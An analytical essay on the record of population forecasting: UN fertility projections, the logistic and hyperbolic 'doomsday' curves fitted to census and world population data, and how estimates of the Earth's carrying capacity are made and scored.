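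By 2012, according to *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, Basten, Coleman and Gu had argued that the UN had no good grounds for expecting fertility to return towards replacement in South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. The UN's modellers responded by capping the average long-run fertility level at 2.1 children per woman, while allowing the data to lower it. The cap is still in the model, but it no longer has much effect because the average is now 1.62.

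### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters in the 1930s assumed fertility rates that proved too low. Fertility in the United States and much of Europe had been falling for decades and dropped further in the Depression. Many demographers expected it to stay low and populations to stop growing. In 1933, a research committee appointed by President Hoover expected the US population to reach between 145 and 190 million during the twentieth century. The population passed 190 million in the early 1960s, and the 2000 census counted 281 million, almost 50% above the top of the range.

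Those forecasters missed the baby boom. The US total fertility rate rose from a little above 2 in the mid-1930s to about 3.7 in the late 1950s. Part of the increase was a tempo effect. Couples who had put off marriage and children during the Depression and the war had them afterwards, while younger couples started early. But timing doesn't account for all of the increase, because the women who had children in the 1950s also had more children over their lifetimes than their predecessors.

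*The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin 2025) finds few rises in the birth rate in recent history. Most came at the end of an economic downturn, as in the United States in 1939, or of a war, as in 1945. Policies have also produced sudden increases, most famously when Romania abolished legal abortion in the 1960s, but these increases rarely lasted. This history gives forecasters today some reason to think another baby boom unlikely, but forecasters in 1933 had similar grounds for thinking so, because American fertility had been falling for more than a century.

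Kenya's fertility fell from about 8 births per woman in the late 1970s to 4.7 in a 1998 survey, but the decline then stalled, and a 2003 survey found 4.9. Several other countries in sub-Saharan Africa had similar pauses, which some researchers attribute partly to disrupted schooling in the 1980s, when many of the women were girls.

A projection will be too low if it assumes that fertility will keep falling and the decline instead pauses. The UN's projection of Africa's population in 2050 rose from about 2.0 billion in its 2008 edition to about 2.4 billion in 2012 and about 2.5 billion in 2024. Part of the increase came from a new statistical model, which projected a slower fertility decline in Africa than the UN had previously expected. Judging by the UN's current projections, the increase was too large for some countries. The projection for Nigeria in 2050 rose from 289 million in the 2008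 edition to 440 million in 2012, then fell to 359 million in 2024. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2050, but the Nigerian figures are so far apart that at least one must be very wrong.

### Do low-fertility countries converge?

If fertility in every country drifts towards a similar long-run level, the differences between low-fertility countries should shrink. Castiglioni, Dalla Zuanna and Tanturri (2021) tested this in *Are demographic indicators really converging in post transitional countries*, using 38 countries whose fertility was already below 2.5 around 1980. They compared the spread of fertility rates projected in the UN's 1980, 1990 and 2000 editions with the actual spread up to 2015.

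The 1980 and 1990 editions projected that fertility would quickly converge on 1.8 to 1.9 children per woman, but the countries' rates stayed about as far apart as before. The 2000 edition correctly projected both the average rate and the lack of convergence. Regional differences grew, and by 2010–15 differences between seven groups of countries accounted for about 80% of the variation in fertility, a larger share than in the 1990s.

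Castiglioni and colleagues observe that the UN's 2017 projections again assumed that low-fertility countries would converge, this time 112 of them on about 1.8 children per woman. They find it hard to see why these countries would converge in the rest of the century when they had not done so before.

The evidence is strong against the 1980 and 1990 editions but less clear against the 2017 edition, because the UN had by then changed what its central figure meant. The newer central path is an average of thousands of simulated futures, so random ups and downs cancel out. Suppose fertility in fifty countries fluctuates around 1.6 children per woman and is typically 0.2 above or below it. The countries' actual rates differ at any moment, but all fifty average paths are at 1.6. Average paths can therefore converge even if the UN expects the countries to remain different. But this defence covers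 only temporary differences. If East Asia and Northern Europe differ for lasting reasons, their average paths should stay apart too, and the growing regional differences suggest that some of the reasons are lasting.

### Is world fertility already below replacement?

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that the UN's central path remains much too high, so they project a peak of 9 billion about three decades before the UN's. They claim that fertility today is lower than the UN's figures and that it will keep falling where the UN expects the decline to slow. These two claims need different evidence.

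Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać* (2026) describes a comparison of the UN's projections of current births with registered births in 37 countries. Each country had more than a million people and birth registration that the UN considers at least 90% complete. According to Aris, these countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. That is a large error for forecasts that were only a year or two old, and the selection of countries looks fair because it was based on data quality.

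The effect on the world rate is small. The 37 countries should have had about 17.7 million births (1.65 / 0.093), out of roughly 130 million a year worldwide. If 1.65 million is a one-year shortfall, removing it lowers world births by about 1.3% and the fertility rate by about 0.03 children per woman. This roughly matches the paper's correction. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news summary of the paper, gives the UN's rate for 2026 as 2.23 and the paper's as at most 2.19. The paper puts world replacement fertility at about 2.2, between the two.

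The margins are so thin that nobody can say when world fertility fell below replacement, or whether it has. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates of world fertility: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. The highest and lowest differ by about twice the correction. Fernández-Villaverde's own date has also moved. In May 2024, Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren’t Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024) reported his estimate that the world had fallen below replacement in 2023. He and Norrick now warn against reading much into the exact year, which seems right.

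Nearly all of the 1.3 billion gap between the two peaks therefore comes from different assumptions about future fertility. The lower peak is close to that of the UN's low scenario, in which population reaches 8.95 billion in 2053 and fertility ends up lower by half a child per woman in every country. A correction of 0.04 to current fertility is less than a tenth of that difference.

A statistical model fitted to fertility in 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023 splits each country's history into a common component, which all countries share to some degree, and a trend of its own. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the common component peaked in 1978 and 219 of the country trends point downwards, with none levelling off. This is good evidence that the decline is widespread, but weaker evidence about fertility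 in 2050, because a trend fitted to past data can't show where the decline will stop, and fertility can't fall in a straight line forever.

The UN's near-term fertility projection is also open to doubt. The world rate fell 12% in the decade to 2023, reaching 2.25, but the UN expects it to be 2.2 in 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world’s birthrate may already be below replacement level*. If it kept falling at the earlier pace, it would be about 2.06 by then. Some slowdown makes sense because a growing share of births are in Africa, where fertility is higher. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that the figures for some African countries overstate births, and incomplete registration there makes this hard to check.

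Their case against a recovery rests partly on arithmetic. If 15 of 100 women have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and 5 have four, they average 1.8 children. If instead 26 have none, 23 have one, 46 have two and 5 have three, the average falls to 1.3, although about three-quarters of the women have as many children as before. Small changes in how many people have a first or third child can therefore move a country from moderately low fertility to very low fertility. The opposite changes would raise fertility just as easily, so the arithmetic explains why fertility can change quickly but not why it should stay low.

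One conjecture is that modern life discourages people from having a third child and makes childlessness easier. On this view, nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to the replacement level of 2.1. *Replacement Fertility* (2024) points out that the overpopulation pessimists of the 1960s to 1980s also worried that nothing anchored fertility at replacement, and their predictions failed badly. The argument applies better to the 1980 edition of the UN projections than to the current one, in which countries with recovered fertility average 1.62.

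*New Paper* (Sawyer, 2026) reproduces the conclusion of researchers who expect a small rebound in fertility from tempo effects but little more. They guess that fertility will be about 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America, perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe, and 1.8 only in very religious societies. They also write that they do not know whether fertility will recover.

Latin America may provide the first evidence of whether women are delaying births or having fewer children. If women there are only delaying, annual fertility rates should rebound. In *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline*, Onofri, Berniell and colleagues (2026) found that women born in the mid-1970s had substantially fewer children over their lives than women born in the mid-1950s, mainly because mothers had smaller families. This is evidence against delay as the only explanation for the decline,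 but it is weaker evidence about the sharp falls of the last ten years, which mostly concern women who could still have more children.

### Bias or a shared surprise

When fertility falls below forecast in dozens of countries, this may be only one piece of evidence that demographers are biased, because a single unexpected fall in fertility makes every earlier forecast too high, as happened with the UN's forecasts for 2000. If the bias were persistent, forecasts made after the fall would also be too high, even though the forecasters could see the lower rates.

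On this test, Japan's first four forecasts look biased. The institute knew the latest rate each time, and assuming no change would have come closer to the 2024 rate than any of the four did. South Korea's repeated forecasts of a recovery also suggest bias, although their target dates are still far off. The UN's forecasts for Latin America may have a similar bias. The Atlantic, quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *Family of three*, reports that Fernández-Villaverde first noticed in 2019 that the UN's figures for the region were too optimistic, and that the gap later became much worse, even though the UN issued new editions in 2022 and 2024.

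The baby boom and the stalled fertility declines in Africa are evidence against a universal bias toward overestimating fertility, because forecasts were too low in both cases. A bias limited to countries that already have very low fertility fits the record better. In all these cases, forecasters expected fertility to follow a familiar pattern. They expected decline in the 1930s and for Africa around 2000, and a return to roughly two children per woman for rich countries after 1980.

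This narrower claim can be tested fairly soon. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares a rival model, NeuralTFR, with the UN's projections for 2038. In 2023, 44 of the populations it covers had fertility below 1.5. NeuralTFR projects that fertility in these populations will rise modestly on average but stay below 1.5 in all of them, whereas the UN projects that nine will return to 1.5 or higher. If few of the nine do, the UN will have repeated its mistake despite the failed recoveries already recorded in South Korea and Japan.

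## Curves fitted to total population

Fertility is the hardest part of a population forecast, and some forecasters have tried to avoid predicting it. They fit a curve to past population totals and extend it, with no separate assumptions about births, deaths or migration. This method needs little data, but it assumes that the equation that fits past totals will also fit future ones.

Two such curves became famous, and they differ in how the growth rate changes as the population gets larger. In the logistic curve, the rate falls until the population stops growing at an upper limit. In the hyperbolic curve, the rate rises, and the population becomes infinite on a definite date.

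### The logistic curve

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst named the logistic curve in 1845, but his work was soon forgotten. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University arrived at the same equation independently in 1920. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints long extracts from both. The equation is:

growth rate = r × (1 − P / L)

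P is the population, L is the upper limit, and r is the growth rate when the population is tiny compared with the limit. At half the limit the population grows at half of r, and at the limit it stops growing. Over time, the population follows an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here m is the year in which the population reaches half its limit. The number of people added each year rises until m and then falls at the same pace, because the curve is symmetrical.

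In Pearl and Reed's account, growth depends partly on a country's "still unutilized potentialities of population support" and slows as people use these up. The limit L is therefore a kind of carrying capacity, but Pearl and Reed estimated it from population counts alone, without measuring land, food or water as other methods do. Their method can produce a limit from any slowdown in growth, whether the cause is a shortage of farmland or a preference for smaller families.

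Because the equation has three unknowns, three counts are enough to fit it. If P1, P2 and P3 are counts at equal intervals, the limit follows from:

1/L = (1/(P1 × P3) − 1/P2²) / (1/P1 + 1/P3 − 2/P2)

Pearl and Reed's curve for the United States passes exactly through the census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, which were 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million. These three counts give the curve's upper limit of 197.27 million. Its inflection point is in 1914, four years after the last count they used.

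### How the American forecast turned out

Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the curve with three new censuses. It was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. They then fitted a second curve to all the counts from 1790 to 1940, which lowered the limit to 184 million. The table compares both curves with the census counts (in millions). The counts from 1950 on come from *U.S. Population Data*, a sheet on the Texas A&M University mathematics department's website.

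| Year | Census count | 1920 curve (limit 197) | 1940 curve (limit 184) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | used in the fit |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | used in the fit |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | used in the fit |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |

For thirty years the 1920 curve was an excellent forecast. It was still only 2% too low in 1950, but by 1970 it was 17% too low and by 2000 it was 34% too low. The population passed the supposed limit of 197 million in about 1967. (The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, but these make up less than 1% of the total.)

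The second curve fitted the sixteen censuses better, with a typical error of 0.88 million against 1.37 million for the first. But it was the worse forecast at every later date, because the three extra censuses included the slow growth of the 1930s, which lowered the fitted limit. The baby boom then raised the growth rate to about 1.7% a year in the 1950s, whereas the 1920 curve gives only 0.7% at the 1950 population.

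Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would stay on its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration of the conditions" under which it had grown, and that they would fit a new curve if conditions did change. This qualification is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, and the forecast is of limited use to anyone who needs to know whether conditions will change. In 1940 Pearl and Reed could not tell whether conditions had changed, and said they would have to wait for the 1950 census to find out.

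### Why early counts barely constrain the limit

Pearl and Reed had data up to the bend in the curve. The limit is almost impossible to estimate from earlier counts alone. If they had fitted the curve to the counts for 1790, 1820 and 1850, the limit would have been 431 million.

The limit of 431 million depends entirely on a slight slowdown in growth between 1820 and 1850. The population grew from 3.929 million in 1790 to 9.638 million in 1820, and growth at the same rate would have taken it to 23.64 million in 1850. The census counted 23.19 million, 1.9% less. With an 1850 count 2% lower, the same calculation would have given a limit of 210 million, and with a count 2% higher it would have given no limit at all.

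The next table extends all three possibilities (in millions). The last column assumes constant growth at the 1790–1820 rate.

| Year | Census count | Limit of 210 million | Limit of 431 million | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1820 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 1850 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| 1880 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 53.4 | 58.0 |
| 1910 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 112 | 142 |
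| 2000 | 281.4 | 194 | 364 | 2,100 |

In 1850 nobody could have chosen between these curves. The three differ by only 4% in that year, and Pearl and colleagues thought a census might be wrong by about as much as their 3.7% error for 1940. The statistician Udny Yule explained why the curves are so close in a 1925 address that Shulman quotes: when a population is small compared with its limit, P/L is close to zero, so logistic growth looks almost the same as growth at a constant rate. Verhulst had used the American censuses of 1790 to 1840 as his example of a population growing as if it had no limit.

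Counts from near the curve's bend are much more informative. If the 1910 count had been 3% higher or lower, Pearl and Reed's limit would have moved only to 216 or 181 million. Their estimate was therefore fairly precise, given the equation, but it was wrong because the growth rate stopped following the equation after 1940. A logistic curve on the Texas A&M sheet, which covers the counts up to 2000, has a limit of 442.5 million. That curve starts from 7.8 million people in 1790, twice the true number, so it hardly describes the history of the American population any better.

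Pearl also fitted logistic curves to world population. According to later accounts, his 1924 estimate of the upper limit was about 2 billion and his 1936 estimate was about 2.6 billion. The world had passed both by the early 1950s. Yule had already given a reason to doubt such fits. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, so a single logistic curve cannot describe a population whose growth rate is rising, as the world's had been for centuries.

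### Growth that speeds up

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started from this acceleration in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students. They argued that animals mostly compete when their numbers rise, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming hazards and therefore grow faster.

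In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population, so it is proportional to the population squared:

dN/dt = c × N²

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/N instead of N. By the chain rule:

d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −c

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero after a finite time, and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. If T is that date:

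N = 1 / (c × (T − t))

Under this law, the growth rate at time t is 1/(T − t), so a population growing at 1.5% a year would become infinite in 1/0.015, or about 67, years. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so the first would take about 33 years, the next 17, then 8, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years. At a constant growth rate, every doubling takes equally long and the population never becomes infinite.

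Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a slightly more general formula:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent was so close to 1 that the simple version almost holds. The typical deviation from the data was 7%, small for a formula covering nearly two thousand years. The date in the denominator falls in mid-November 2026, and they called it Friday, 13 November. They gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

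They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures measure how close fits to earlier data would have come to the 1960 fit, not how accurate any of the fits were, since none had been checked against an outcome. The paper's other argument for confidence was that the forecast went only 4% beyond the last observation, or about 70 years after nearly 2,000 years of data. But over those 70 years, the fitted curve rose from about 3 billion people to infinity.

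### How the formula did

The date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. The table compares the formula's values with later estimates (in billions). The estimates for 2010 and 2020 are from *Rapid Growth of the World Population and Its Socioeconomic Results*.

| Year | Formula | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −11% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% |
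| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | +58% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | +241% |

Accounts differ on when the formula failed. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that it fell behind from around 1993, but *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s.

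Most of the disagreement comes from the growth rates. Between 1965 and 1980 the population grew by a little under 2% a year, slightly faster than the formula's 1.85%. Between 1980 and 2000 it grew by about 1.7% a year, while the formula predicted 2.8%. The formula had therefore stopped matching actual growth by about 1980. But its total was 11% too low then and did not overtake the actual population until the mid-1990s, so anyone who checked only the totals would have noticed the failure some fifteen years late.

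The economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the formula in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his claim that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. That may be true of the UN's first projections, but not of its later ones. The formula was 11% too low for 1980, while the UN's 1968 forecast for that year was almost exactly right. For 2000, the formula's error was more than twice that of the UN's worst forecast.

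### Was it meant seriously?

The paper's subtitle made the prediction conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years, which would make it a projection rather than a forecast. But the text also said that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years. The paper proposed avoiding it with a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This mechanism would have to halve the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family.

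The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, is sure that von Foerster did not expect a doomsday. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) describes the article as a tongue-in-cheek argument that people should limit population growth before finite resources did, and criticises Birchenall for missing this. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern (2026) calls the article something of a sensation but is less certain of its purpose. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character. MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers that *Science* once sent him a letter about the article, which von Foerster mistook for criticism and answered with a withering rebuttal. He had to rewrite his reply when he learned that the letter was a joke.

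In other letters, mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily, and von Foerster and his coauthors responded by defending the mathematics. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography kept citing the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value. Since many readers took the curve seriously, it seems fair to judge it, though not to count the date against von Foerster as a sincere forecast.

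The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, close to what the paper recommended. This is weak evidence that the warning averted the outcome it predicted, because world population growth had already peaked by 1963, according to an ABC News report cited by IBTimes UK. Three years is too short for a paper in *Science* to have changed the number of children people were having.

### One past, many futures

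The hyperbola has the same weakness as the early logistic fits, because several curves match the same history but give different forecasts. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, with population becoming infinite in 2030. The curve in *Hominid evolution* (2010) agrees well with the data before 2000 and becomes infinite in about 2040. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a similar curve fitted to world economic output up to 1973 becomes infinite in 2005.

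Other curves never reach infinity, such as one in *Footprints to singularity* whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. This curve stays within 17% of the population figures back to the year 1000, except for 2010. For November 2026 it gives about 13.7 billion people, which is much too high but finite. The 5.5-year margin that von Foerster and colleagues gave covered only the uncertainty within their own formula, not the possibility that a different formula was right or that the pattern would end.

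Birchenall thinks von Foerster and colleagues were mistaken to treat the demographic conditions of their own time as permanent. He points out that somebody in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Pearl and Reed made the same kind of mistake in the other direction. In the American counts, the growth rate fell as the population rose, and they extended that line down to zero. In the world figures, the growth rate rose with the population, and von Foerster and colleagues extended that line upwards. Both lines fitted the past well, but nothing in the earlier totals showed when the trends would change. Pearl and Reed's line failed when Americans began having more children, and von Foerster and colleagues' line failed when people in most of the world began having fewer.

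A forecaster who has to specify births can at least notice when a curve implies an impossible birth rate. Between 2010 and 2020, the 1960 formula requires growth of about 9% a year. Even if nobody died, that would take more than 90 births a year for every thousand people. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so each would need to have about 13 children between ages 15 and 49, or one about every three years.

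## Estimates of how many people the Earth can support

In 1679 Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, the Dutch pioneer of the microscope, estimated that the Earth could support 13.4 billion people. According to Live Science's *How many people can Earth support?*, he reckoned that Holland occupied one part in 13,400 of the habitable land and had a million inhabitants:

13,400 × 1 million = 13.4 billion

That was more than twenty times the world population of his day. The method assumes that Holland was full and that the rest of the habitable land could support people as densely. *One Planet, How Many People?* (2012), a review by the UN Environment Programme, identifies both assumptions as weaknesses. Holland wasn't full, since the two provinces that now cover roughly the same area have about 6.7 million people. Scaling up their density would give 90 billion. Holland also relied on land elsewhere, importing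 much of its grain from the Baltic.

### Dividing a resource by the need for it

A more common method picks one resource, usually food, and divides the supply by what each person needs:

people supported = land × yield / grain needed per person

The biologist Edward O. Wilson used this method. According to the campaign group Population Connection, he estimated that 3.5 billion acres (1.4 billion hectares) of arable land could produce 2 billion tons of grain a year, enough for about 10 billion vegetarians. That works out to a yield of 1.4 tonnes per hectare and 200 kg of grain per person a year.

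An estimator can choose different values for both the yield and the diet. The world's average cereal yield is now about three times Wilson's figure. An American diet requires roughly 800 kg of grain per person a year, most of it as animal feed. The table uses Wilson's land area and varies only the yield and the diet.

| Yield | 200 kg of grain per person | 800 kg of grain per person |
|---|---|---|
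| 1.4 tonnes per hectare | 10 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 4.2 tonnes per hectare | 30 billion | 7.5 billion |

The highest estimate, 30 billion people, is twelve times the lowest, 2.5 billion. Neither is realistic, because the high estimate assumes that the world plants all its arable land with grain and eats no meat, which nobody expects, and the low one assumes yields a third of today's. In the review *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, Goff (2025) similarly treats the results of a study of American farmland as lower bounds, because the study held land use per unit of food at its present level and farming may improve.

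Food supply is also a poor guide to future population size. In *How many people can the Earth support?*, the demographer Cohen (2017) calculated that the annual harvest of 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals could give 10 to 12 billion people enough energy. People ate only 43% of the harvest, animals ate 36%, and the rest went to industry and other uses. Nearly 800 million of the 7.5 billion people alive were undernourished, mostly because they could not afford the grain. Cohen adds that population often grows fastest in the poor countries with the least food, which is hard to explain if food limits population growth.

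Some estimators calculate a limit for each of several resources and take the lowest. If a region has enough food for 12 million people, water for 9 million and fuel for 15 million, its limit is 9 million. Adding a resource to the list can lower the limit but never raise it. The method also ignores links between resources. With enough fuel, the region could desalinate seawater and raise its water limit. Links can also make shortages spread. UNEP gives the example of fertiliser, which factories make from natural gas, so a gas shortage can cause a food shortage. Computer models can follow such links over time, and in the 1970s some of them produced scenarios with dates for a collapse.

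### The ecological footprint

Footprint accounting converts what people consume in a year into the area of productive land and sea needed to supply it and to absorb the resulting carbon dioxide. It then compares that area with the productive area that exists, called biocapacity, and expresses the result as a number of Earths.

In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, the ecologist Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) put today's use at 1.7 Earths. They aim for half an Earth, to leave a margin:

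sustainable population = 8 billion × 0.5 / 1.7 = 2.35 billion

A target of one whole Earth would give 4.7 billion people. Goff describes an earlier estimate by Lianos and Pseiridis, who used the footprint to arrive at an optimum of 3.1 billion.

The estimate depends even more on technology than on the target. Carbon dioxide accounts for about 60% of the world's footprint. If everyone consumed as much as now but used only carbon-free energy, the footprint would drop to about 0.7 Earths. The same formula would then give a limit of nearly 12 billion people for one Earth, or about 6 billion for half of one.

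In *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, the philosopher Cafaro (2026) argues against counting on such improvements. Societies have never cut their consumption on a large scale, he writes, and new technology has usually increased the total use of energy and materials. He therefore calls the world overpopulated if its large population is helping to cause grave ecological harm and a smaller one would make that harm significantly easier to avoid. This definition does not depend on a numerical limit and is a sensible way to judge the present, but a limit calculated from today's energy supply is a poor guide to 2100.

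### What two surveys found

Cohen reviewed 66 published estimates in a 1995 book. He left one, of between 10^16 and 10^18 people, off his chart. According to Cohen (2024), in *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?*, half of the other 65 were between 4 and 16 billion. Those from the later twentieth century ranged from less than 1 billion to more than 1,000 billion.

*Reconsidering the Limits to World Population*, a 2004 meta-analysis by the Dutch economists Van den Bergh and Rietveld, statistically combined 94 earlier estimates, with a median of 7.7 billion people. Its abstract says the estimates came from 69 studies, but Bradshaw and colleagues give the number as 51. For current technology, Van den Bergh and Rietveld set bounds of 0.65 billion and 98 billion. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the low figure assumes little technology and scarce water.

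Van den Bergh and Rietveld called 7.7 billion, the median of 94 figures, the best point estimate. This median is hard to interpret because some of the figures are for the most people who could survive and others are for the most who could live comfortably. Many of the figures also come from the same studies, so they are not 94 independent estimates.

If these estimates all measured one fixed quantity, they should have come closer together as knowledge improved. Cohen found instead that they had spread further apart, with no trend up or down. The wider spread may partly reflect the larger number of estimates from recent decades, since a larger collection usually has more extreme members. Still, the estimates show no sign of agreement. A 2020 model by researchers at St Olaf College and the University of Oregon, quoted in Wikenigma's *human population limits*, put the maximum at more than 200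 billion with existing technology. That is about 85 times the footprint estimate of Bradshaw and colleagues, which also assumes today's technology. The two differ largely because the 2020 model estimates how many people could be kept alive, however undesirable the result.

Estimators might also be anchoring on the population around them. Pueyo, who writes a newsletter, notes that the most common estimate is about 8 billion, close to today's population, and blames a lack of imagination. The dates don't fit this explanation well. The world had about 5.7 billion people when Cohen's book appeared and 6.4 billion when the meta-analysis did, and it did not reach 7.7 billion until about 2019. Leeuwenhoek's estimate was far from the population of his day, although the limits Pearl derived from logistic curves were only slightly above the population at the time. A peak in a chart that pools three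 centuries of estimates cannot show whether each estimate was close to the population of its time. A proper test would divide each estimate by the world population in its year of publication and check whether the ratios cluster around 1.

### A limit inferred from growth rates

Bradshaw and colleagues based their main estimates on a plot of world population's growth rate against its size, without using data on food, water or land. The growth rate rose with population between 1800 and 1949. Since 1962 it has fallen as population has risen, close to a straight line that accounts for 95% of the variation. Extending that line to zero growth gives a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people, reached between 2067 and 2076. Pearl and Reed used the same straight-line relationship, fitted to earlier data.

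The paper calculates a sustainable population of 2.47 billion, the population corresponding to the earlier period's highest growth rate, 1.1% a year. It dates that rate to 1929–30, when the world had only about 2.1 billion people by the usual estimates, so the 2.47 billion presumably comes from the fitted line. Either way, rapid growth does not show that the Earth could have supported that many people indefinitely.

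Bradshaw and colleagues find it reassuring that the footprint gives a similar estimate, 2.35 billion. But that estimate assumes a target of half an Earth, and a target of 0.7 would have given 3.3 billion. They later called the choice of target "inconsequential" because every target below one Earth implies that there are far too many people. They are right about that, but the close match between the two estimates depends on the target chosen, so it is weak evidence for either number.

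The ecologist Phillip Haubrock published a critical comment in the same journal. His main objection is that growth slowed because of the demographic transition, the shift from high to low death and birth rates that most countries have gone through, and not because humanity had passed a limit. In *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) answer that the transition describes what happened but does not explain it. They point out that fertility in the Indian state of Kerala had fallen to about 1.8 children per woman by 1991 although incomes were modest, while women in Saudi Arabia averaged nearly 5.8 children between 1980 and 2000 despite the country's wealth.

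These examples show that income alone doesn't determine fertility, but they don't help the case for a limit. The reply attributes Kerala's decline to schooling, public health services and the position of women, none of which is a shortage. The original paper also found that life expectancy rose throughout the period of slowing growth. Bradshaw and colleagues respond that a limit can work through the cost of raising children or a sense of crowding, without famine. That may be so, but if almost any reason for having fewer children can count as the effect of a limit, a fall in growth is no longer evidence that resources are running short.

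They concede two of Haubrock's other points: that no "sustainable" number can be free of value judgements, and that two quantities that both rise over time, such as population and temperature, can be correlated without one causing the other.

The maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion is a forecast with a date, unlike the estimate of 2.5 billion. Its lower end is 1.4 billion above the UN's projected peak, so one of the two will probably look clearly wrong by the 2070s. Not every recent figure is presented as a limit. Маршак, in *Ученые предложили сократить население Земли до 4 миллиардов*, reports on a 2026 study that recommends a gradual, voluntary decline to about 4 billion by 2200. People could disagree with this goal, but the actual population in 2200 would not prove it right or wrong.

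### What it would take to score an estimate

A carrying-capacity estimate holds only under its stated conditions, which can change. Suppose a 1970 estimate had put the limit at 5 billion people, given the crop yields of the time. The population passed 5 billion in 1987, but yields had risen by then, so the estimate could still have been correct for 1970 yields. It would have misled anyone who read it as a fixed limit. A fair grader would score the conditional claim separately from the unstated forecast that yields would stay the same, and only the forecast has clearly failed.

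Few estimates state their conditions fully. Cohen lists eleven questions that an author would have to answer to do so, including how much inequality people will accept, how far ahead to look and how much the population may vary over time. To illustrate the last question, he supposes that the Earth could support only 1 billion people during an ice age, and asks whether people would want to keep the population at 1 billion throughout or let it rise to 8 billion or more in warm periods and fall back in cold ones. Cohen concludes that the concept of human carrying capacity has "questionable scientific content".

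Even when the conditions have held, an author can still reply that the population is in overshoot, living for a while on stocks that it is using up. Bradshaw and colleagues make this argument about fossil fuels, and it is a coherent one. Imagine a town whose rainfall supplies enough water for 10,000 people, but which has 15,000 inhabitants and a large underground reserve. Each year the town draws from the reserve what 5,000 people use. If the reserve holds 100,000 person-years of water, the town can go on like this for twenty years:

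100,000 / 5,000 = 20 years

Until then, no one could tell from the town's population or standard of living that it was above its limit, but they could tell from the wells, where the water level would fall every year. Checking a claim of overshoot therefore means measuring stocks such as groundwater, soil and fish, and the carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere.

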